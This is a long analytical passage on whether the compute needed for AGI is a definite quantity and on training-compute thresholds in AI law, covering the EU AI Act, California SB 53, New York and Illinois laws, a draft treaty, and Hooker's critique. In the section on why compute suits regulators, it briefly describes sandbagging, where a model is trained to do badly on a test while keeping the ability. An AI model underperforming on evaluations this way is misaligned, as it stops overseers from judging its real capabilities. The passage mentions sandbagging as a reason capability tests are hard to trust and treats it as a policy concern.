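Even a sound bound on compute may be of little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. If the physical compute of the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it will reach the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP around 2052. This projection leaves out better algorithms for language models because they don't reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution. If the simulation also had to include the animals' surroundings, which the anchor leaves out, and needed the 10^60 FLOP given by Cotra's critic, the date would be around 2086. In practice, spending would reach a limit long before either date.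 The bound supports the belief that some finite amount of compute is enough for AGI, but it gives very little reason to doubt a forecast of 2030 or 2070.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Alexander wrote in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but that none had appeared. Improvements in AI, he wrote, still behaved like multipliers on compute. He counted two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and around 2024 developers began to have models reason at length before answering. Alexander judged the second break too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. He still credited Yudkowsky with a sound argument that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

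One critic replied that long reasoning was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-5, on the critic's estimate, used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Another participant answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training. Whether long reasoning counts as a new "paradigm" hardly affects whether the compute requirement is fixed. The training compute needed for a given level of performance fell for a reason that Cotra's halving time did not include, and the drop was well within the range her distribution allowed for.

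The same critic also objected to the method. Rough estimates work because errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. If one guess has no connection to the truth, we can no longer rely on the errors canceling, and averaging several anchors doesn't fix this. The critic took the evolution anchor, in which tiny worms do nearly all the computing, as a sign that the whole procedure had lost its connection to reality. This is a fair objection to giving the anchor 10% of the weight in a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound, where only the total matters.

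### Lookup tables and fastest programs

Both sides in that dispute assume that R has a value. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question. For a finite test, if any program passes, some program passes with the fewest FLOP, because FLOP totals are non-negative whole numbers and any nonempty set of such numbers has a smallest member.

That program may be useless. MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam for language models, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. The correct answers fit in about five kilobytes, and a program that looks them up scores 100% without any floating-point operations.

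The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational version of this in 1981. His machine stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It would talk as well as the people who wrote the entries, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, and so that behaviour alone doesn't make something intelligent. The example also undermines a naive definition of the compute AGI needs, because looking things up takes almost no arithmetic.

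No one could build Block's machine. If each word of a 1,000-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10^1000 entries, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A limit on memory therefore rules out the machine. But the five-kilobyte answer list fits within any reasonable limit, so the definition must also require generality, tested with new questions from a range far too large to store.

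The same trick works on training. A "training program" that already contains the finished weights can print them with no arithmetic, so its training compute is zero. To block this, the definition has to limit both the length of the program and the data the builder supplies at the start. With these limits, a smallest FLOP total exists again if some permitted program succeeds. Finding that total is hard, because there are about 2^8,000,000 possible programs of one megabyte alone.

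Someone who wants full generality might prefer to test a system on everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that does this in principle:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

An agent π interacts with an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect from the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer program could generate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which compares a person with a population. A population of machines would change with every new model.

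No computer can calculate this score exactly. It would have to sum over infinitely many environments and find the shortest program for each. To do that, it would have to know which of the shorter candidates eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls that choice "highly nontrivial". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines an agent's score.

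A tester could still estimate the score from a sample of environments. A more serious problem for estimating compute is that the formula sets no passing score and does not account for how much computation an agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, could not run on any real computer. To work out how much compute a given score takes, a researcher must add both a passing score and a limit on resources, which makes the test finite again.

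In a paper published in 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program, which seems an even stronger objection to a compute threshold. For any given speed-up, such as from 2^t steps to t steps, there is a function with the following property. For every program that computes it, another program computes the same function and achieves that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. If general intelligence were such a function, it would have no minimum compute.

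The theorem does not apply to a finite test of general intelligence, because its guarantee allows finitely many exceptions, and every question on the test could be one of them. Blum also constructed his functions specially for the proof, and nobody has shown that reasoning or language is like them. The proof gives no general method for finding the faster programs, so it gives no reason to expect that researchers will keep discovering them.

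### One system, many crossing points

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter note that standard tests, correctly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. A single scale therefore works for people, but it fails for machines, and did long before language models, because some intelligence tests include mental arithmetic and digit recall, which are trivial for a computer.

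Current AI systems are uneven at a much higher level. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems produced a proof about when solutions to the equations of fluid flow break down, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Few experts could do any one of these, yet the directors of the DeepMind Institute pointed out that the systems of that year still failed at some basic tasks.

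Suppose, as an invented example, that with the methods of a given year a system matches skilled adults at mathematics after 10^25 FLOP of training, at planning after 10^27 and at visual reasoning after 10^30. AGI would then take at least 10^30 FLOP under a definition that requires all three abilities, and 10^27 under one that requires any two. If a definition also requires long-term memory, but the design freezes the weights after training and provides no other way to store memories, no amount of training compute will meet that definition until someone changes the design.

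*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relies on a single test. It treats a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, and its fitted curve reaches that score at about 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's training used roughly that much compute, but GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. The estimate depends on the pass mark as well as the test. Nobody has explained why general intelligence should begin at 90%, and on the same curve a score of 95% requires about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

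Other critics object to the comparison with people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. It adds that human competence depends on the task, because people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* suggests that people equate their own intelligence with generality partly out of self-flattery. It also notes that if a system divides its energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

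That last point would be decisive only if tasks had nothing in common. A system that learns algebra for physics can use it in economics without learning it again. The objection to human reference points is stronger, but a definition can address it by specifying a sample of adults and a set of tasks, as Burnell and colleagues do. This gives a definite standard, though not the only reasonable one, and a different sample may lead to a different amount of compute.

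When a forecaster converts these amounts of compute into dates, rapid growth in effective compute reduces the differences between tests, as it does between anchors. This holds only while that growth continues, and only for abilities that improve with scale.

### Equal totals, unequal work

Even with one agreed test, the compute needed to pass it is hard to express in a single unit, because serial and parallel steps are not interchangeable. Yudkowsky points out that a processor that performs 1,000 steps in sequence each second can imitate 1,000 slow processors that each perform one. The slow processors generally can't imitate the fast one, because a step that depends on the previous step can't start until that step finishes. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain relies on billions of them working in parallel. If a problem takes a million steps, each dependent on the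 last, a processor running at a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. At 100 steps per second, the same problem takes nearly three hours, and adding neurons doesn't shorten that time.

A brain may therefore use an enormous number of parallel operations on work that a chip could do with a short sequence. Synapses are also noisy, so the brain would need many of them to add two 16-bit numbers exactly, as transistors do. Yudkowsky concludes with great confidence that a sufficiently skilled builder could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

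His argument from energy is weaker. He puts the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. But that figure compares energy use, and a brain can waste energy on every operation while needing few operations. The advantage in sequential speed also shrinks on AI chips, which gain most of their speed by working in parallel. An A100 runs at about 1.4 billion cycles per second, so to reach its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s it must perform more than 200,000 operations per cycle. If a problem doesn't have that many independent operations to run at once, most of the chip is idle.

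That top speed also applies only to 16-bit numbers. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA rates the same chip at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, a sixteenth as much. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs sixteen times as many chips in 32-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit to finish in the same time. Networks usually learn almost as well with less precise arithmetic, so the 32-bit model would not be nearly sixteen times better. FLOP totals also leave out the time that chips spend moving data. A large group of slow machines can finish later than one fast machine, despite a higher combined speed, if they constantly wait for each other's results.

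How much this matters depends on the comparison. Two clusters of similar chips that train similar models in the same number format do comparable work per FLOP. Changing the format can raise or lower the hardware cost about tenfold, which is small next to Cotra's range but large for a company just below a legal threshold. The problem is worst when converting brain activity to FLOP, a step on which every biological anchor depends. Carlsmith's range for this conversion spans four orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the true requirement lies near the bottom of that range or below it.

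### A falling quantity can still have a date

The compute needed for a capability can fall every year and still have a definite value on each date, as the repeated measurements for AlexNet show. Similarly, the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of more than 100,000 since 2001, but a laboratory can still quote a price on any given day.

Yudkowsky never denied this, since he treats R in his own argument as a real quantity that depends on knowledge. The reply refutes only the cruder claim that a requirement that changes over time is not a real quantity. It does not answer his point about ignorance. Researchers could measure the requirement for AlexNet because AlexNet existed, but nobody has measured the requirement for AGI at any date.

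The date is also imprecise. Yudkowsky notes that some researchers may already know things that the rest of the field does not, so "the algorithms of 2020" could mean the published ones or the best ones in any laboratory. In Davidson's thought experiment, experts get another two to five years to experiment, and they would presumably learn more in that time. A forecaster can simply choose a definition, but the choice could change the estimate by an order of magnitude or more.

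Dating the estimate doesn't solve the problem of uneven ability. At any given date, matching the human median on most tasks requires a different amount of compute from matching it on all of them, and no amount may be enough to meet some standards with the methods of the time. This is the best reason to deny that "the compute needed for AGI" is a single quantity. The objections about lookup tables and number formats are easier to answer, because a definition can limit memory, require new questions, and specify the hardware and precision. Blum's theorem is not a problem for any finite test.

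## The view that training compute is a workable proxy in law

A lawmaker can accept most of these objections and still find training compute useful. Countries set a minimum age for driving although nobody can say when a given teenager becomes a safe driver. Age is easy to check and roughly related to safety, and applicants must still pass a driving test. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on similar grounds. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, but think regulators have nothing better for deciding which general-purpose models to examine first.

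### Why compute is convenient for regulators

Their case takes the links from compute to loss and from loss to capability, and adds one from capability to risk. More capable models tend to be riskier, partly because criminals can do more with them and partly because more people come to depend on them. Every link has exceptions. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on a few of those tasks even larger models did better again. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a capable model and how well society can defend itself. Testing a model's abilities is a more direct guide to its risk than measuring its training compute, so the case for compute rests mainly on practical advantages.

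One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because they have to plan and pay for tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore require them to have protections against theft in place before the model's weights exist. Capability tests come too late for that, and forecasts of an unfinished model's capabilities are unreliable.

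Outsiders can also check the training compute figure. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or its training data. Checking a capability test is harder, because an inspector needs access to the model and the skill to test it, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. It is even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

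A developer who avoids a compute threshold by using less training compute will get a weaker model with the same algorithm. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a company can choose tests that suit it or train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability, a practice known as sandbagging. Heim and Koessler do not count better algorithms as evasion, since these improvements come from gradual research across the field. That is fair to developers, but it does not reduce the risk from a capable model trained below the threshold.

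Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they considered optimistic. Most universities and start-ups can't spend that much on one run, so a high threshold exempts them. Yo Shavit, who has studied how governments could verify rules on large training runs, argued in June 2026 that a compute threshold protects smaller models. A developer far below the threshold needs only a short calculation to show that the law doesn't apply. If the law covered "dangerous" models instead, every developer would have to determine whether its model was dangerous.

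This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $7 million in 2031, and many more companies will be able to afford it.

The other candidates for a first measure have worse problems. Regulators could count parameters, but some designs add parameters without adding much capability, and developers can remove many from a finished model with little loss. The number of users is unknown until release. Effective compute accounts for algorithmic progress by giving a model credit for better methods. But to calculate it, regulators would have to agree on how and when to measure performance, and companies would have to reveal how efficient their algorithms are. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally, but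 advise regulators against it for now.

### Filter first, test afterwards

Heim and Koessler think the burden of a legal duty should depend on the quality of the measure that triggers it, so a crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly light and easy to lift. Crossing a compute threshold might require a company to notify the government, test the model and secure its weights, and the company could relax these precautions if the tests were reassuring. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full study of the ecological risk. The European Union requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society.

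On this view, most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright, so rules against those harms should apply to models of any size.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give each kind of threshold its own job.

| Kind of threshold | Example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than 10^25 FLOP | Selects models for scrutiny and a few precautions |
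| Capability | The model can give working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon | Triggers further safety measures, or a pause |
| Risk | The chance of a successful biological attack may rise by no more than a stated amount | Sets the harm society will accept, once estimates are good enough |

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation has a long record of accidents and component failures from which to estimate such rates, but AI has little comparable data. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Someone, ideally a regulator, first sets the acceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. Analysts then trace how a model could contribute to that harm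 and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk, without safeguards, would exceed the limit. Training compute plays no part in the calculation and only determines which companies have to run the tests.

When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses it, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below it, so that mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. This is a reason to set the threshold low, though doing so removes some of the protection for small developers.

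### The thresholds in force

| Rule | Amount | Meaning of a larger figure | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | The provider can contest it, and the Commission can add smaller models |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | A sign that the model is general-purpose | It must generate language, or images or video from text |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
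| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A "frontier model" | More duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | A "frontier model" | The same revenue test |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | A "frontier model" | The same revenue test, plus yearly outside audits |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the design that Heim and Koessler recommend. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and its other duties include testing the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack.

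A provider can try to rebut this presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, based on factors such as its data, abilities and number of users. The Act therefore allows for correction when the threshold includes a safe model or leaves out a dangerous one, although the Commission must first notice the dangerous model.

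The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use compute for a different purpose, to indicate which models are general-purpose. The AI Act places some duties on every provider of such a model, such as documentation and a copyright policy. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers wanted to know what that meant, so the guidelines give an indicative criterion. A model meets it if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

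The figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. By the 6ND formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute alone is not enough to meet this criterion. The guidelines give the example of a model trained to transcribe speech, which can exceed 10^23 FLOP and produces text but falls outside the definition because it does only one narrow task. Models that play chess, sharpen images or simulate the weather also fall outside, because large training runs don't make them general. The guidelines also allow that a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may be general.

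None of these laws defines AGI, and only the 10^23 FLOP threshold uses compute as a sign of generality. The generality it requires is modest, since GPT-3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, would qualify.

The American order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models, higher than any existing model had reached. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a general model above it, though several had probably passed the European threshold. Companies above the American threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because researchers know much less about how such models improve with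 compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe an export rule that also used 10^26, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the administration decided to rescind in May 2025.

The states kept the compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the law would not cover a chess program trained with 10^27 operations. California thus defines generality in words and uses compute to pick out the largest general models.

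SB 53 requires every frontier developer in California to publish basic information about a new frontier model when it releases it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must describe the developer's capability thresholds. Compute therefore selects a model first and capability tests come afterwards, but the company chooses the tests and the capability thresholds. Unlike the European rules, SB 53 doesn't let a developer rebut the classification, so a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model.

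The law's supporters narrowed it to get it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they dropped mandatory audits, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation.

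An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had protected small developers in another way. According to a separate California Assembly analysis, its initial definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute also cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the price condition was already slightly stricter than the compute condition, and it would have become stricter every year as computation got cheaper. A price test protects small companies for longer than a compute test, but it exempts more capable models each year, even if algorithms never improve.

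New York moved towards California's approach. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used a $100 million test based on compute costs. The Act, overhauled in 2026, now applies the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California and Illinois, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, identifies these audits as the main difference from the other two states' laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the requirements for audits and risk-management plans follow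 in January 2028.

Illinois therefore attached a more expensive duty to the same compute threshold that California had used for lighter duties. Heim and Koessler's rule would suggest a higher threshold for a stricter duty. The revenue test reduces the conflict, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can pay for an audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Mandatory transparency suits a crude filter such as a compute threshold, because a company that publishes a plan for a harmless model loses some time and money but can still release the model.

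Laws may continue to combine financial and compute thresholds. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) because it would limit how much of their compute these developers may use for frontier research.

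### Which way a threshold should move

In 2024, Heim and Koessler sorted possible thresholds by how they compared with the largest models of the time. Training runs at the frontier used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American order's covered only models beyond it, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have been very cautious and covered many harmless models.

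They also reported that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the frontier range would have risen to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Both the European and the American thresholds would then be below that range, which had been the most cautious place to set them, although no legislator had chosen to be more cautious. Heim and Koessler read the European definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to a moving frontier, which implies that the Commission should keep raising its threshold.

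Algorithmic progress, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold, because it makes smaller training runs riskier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would have to drop to about 10^24 by 2026 to catch equally capable models. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall, because society may get better at coping with a given capability, or regulators may learn that it was less dangerous than they feared. But the same progress is also a reason to raise the threshold, because lowering it would bring more small developers with modest resources under the law, as cheaper chips are already doing.

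A fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it, which they expect to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Regulators could manage that number, but the level of capability at the threshold would rise quickly. If compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, the moving threshold would rise about twelvefold a year in effective compute, compared with threefold for a fixed one. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to watch the newest models, but not one worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, that stays dangerous after it becomes common.

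Each of these changes requires legal authority. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the European threshold and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler object to the second reason as it stands, because cheaper hardware changes who can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP but not what the resulting model can do. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

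The advice on what to count has also become outdated. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to measure only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that the compute used to train models to reason has since grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed the compute used for pretraining.

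### A ban above a fixed amount

The most demanding use of a compute threshold is in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Like him, Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how much compute dangerous AI requires, and for that reason they set the limit low.

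The draft has three limits:

- It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so the coalition could not withdraw them but could try to prevent large improvements.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs permission. It must submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

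Smaller runs need no approval. To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, to be in a monitored facility. At top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An owner could therefore break the ban with unmonitored chips only by running them for a very long time or by secretly linking several groups. The draft also counts operations so that developers cannot lower the total by changing the number format.

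The draft treats an unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The coalition's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a developer would need permission before training. Under the European presumption, a company can train the model first and then contest the presumption.

Koessler and her co-authors reject this use of compute because they consider it too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The draft also goes against Heim and Koessler's advice to pair strict duties with high thresholds, since it sets a ban at a figure below the frontier. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. If a single mistake could lead to human extinction, testing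 the finished model is too late. That premise is a good reason to tolerate a crude measure and many needless prohibitions, but anyone who considers extinction very unlikely will see a ban on useful research, based on a number that its own proponents call a guess.

The draft provides for changes to its limits. The technical body would test models trained in the permitted range to see what a given amount of compute could achieve. Its director could lower a limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could prevent a lower limit from lasting beyond thirty days.

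Lowering the limits would not be enough if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would match today's run of 10^24 FLOP after a little more than four years. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong even if it were. A single discovery can also bring years of average progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

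The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. In terms of Yudkowsky's inequality, it tries to limit both the available compute, C, and the knowledge, k, that determines how much compute is required. To enforce the research restrictions, the coalition would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. Enforcement would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Heim and Koessler value compute because outsiders can verify it. But the draft's compute limit stays meaningful only while the research restrictions work, and outsiders would find those much harder to verify than the number of chips.

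## The view that compute thresholds measure the wrong thing

The draft treaty and the laws in force are all based on the assumption that training compute is at least a rough guide to danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when the first compute thresholds appeared, doubts that it is. In her 2024 essay, she accepts that counting FLOP has some practical advantages, since the total doesn't depend on which chips a developer uses and a cloud company could probably work it out. But she thinks the link between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so fast, that thresholds in their current form are likely to fail.

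### Hooker's case against the FLOP count

Small models were improving much faster than expected for their size. Hooker tracks scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In about two years, the best daily score among models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

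This comparison overstates the point because it measures parameters rather than compute. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, though it had about twenty times as many parameters. Llama still outperformed Falcon, which had come out only seven months earlier.

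Hooker attributes such gains mostly to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute. Developers teach a finished model to follow instructions, let it reason step by step, connect it to search engines and other tools, or give it whole books to read with a question. They also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. She cites an estimate that some techniques of this kind improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, above California's.

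Hooker also expects a different design to replace today's networks because she considers the way they use compute so wasteful. They are trained on every example about equally often, so they learn common patterns early and use most of the additional compute on rare ones. If the design changes, any threshold based on the old relationship between compute and performance would be irrelevant.

Even if compute predicted performance perfectly, it could still be a poor guide to risk. A compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler would answer that a first filter should treat them alike, because later tests can distinguish them. Hooker's biological example is harder to answer. The protein model xTrimoPGLM was trained with about six times the compute threshold that the American order set for biological models,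 yet it did not seem any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping the biological share of the training data just below half. The model would then face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

Some risks do grow with model size. Hooker reports that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private information from their training data. But these problems already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. She infers that lawmakers chose their thresholds because they were worried about dangers nobody had yet observed, and she wants them to name those dangers so that researchers can check whether compute predicts them.

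Researchers have had mixed success with such predictions so far. Results for particular abilities are often inconsistent, and many scaling laws are based on fewer than a hundred models. There are exceptions, such as one line of work in which skill at writing code improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A regulator worried about malicious software may therefore have better grounds for a compute threshold than one worried about persuasion or biology, although writing good code and breaking into a network are different skills.

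Hooker's last argument is that fixed cut-offs for low birth weight and blood alcohol work because these quantities follow a stable bell curve, whereas the compute used for AI models is extremely skewed and changes every year. The shape of the curve probably matters less than she suggests. Incomes are very skewed too, and fixed tax bands work well enough until inflation erodes them. A fixed threshold works as long as the number keeps its meaning, but the meaning of a given amount of compute changes over time.

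Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, like the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10%. This would guarantee them a steady supply of models to study. But a developer couldn't know before training where its model would rank, and the number of models examined would depend on which ones regulators included in the ranking. Adding 1,800 small variants made by hobbyists to a list of 200 models, for example, would increase the top 5% from ten models to a hundred.

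### How her predictions fared

Hooker's point about performance gains that don't show up in training compute has held up best. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from long reasoning at inference. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. These Claude models also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though the law was surely meant to cover the most capable models of the day.

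She was also right that officials would soon have to revisit their thresholds. California enacted its threshold in September 2025, and legislators proposed a lower one in December 2026.

Her complaint that the thresholds were "decorative", because almost no existing model exceeded them, soon became outdated. The first model known to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025, about seven months after she wrote. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that amount by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold can cover more and more models while missing some of the best.

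The new design she expected has not arrived. If Alexander is right that improvements still act as multipliers on compute, the relationship has shifted steadily instead of breaking down. That is easier for regulators to handle, because they can adjust for a steady shift if they can measure it and have the authority to do so.

### Critics with other aims

Hooker wanted regulators to pay more attention to models already in use. Other critics worry that compute thresholds will cover too many models.

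Michelle Lopes Maldonado made this case in August 2026 in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She points out that the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations to single out a handful of systems, but the threshold is on course to cover a couple of hundred. Every developer above it pays for risk plans, reports and sometimes audits, even if its models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. She also thinks a category that includes hundreds of models no longer identifies the exceptional ones.

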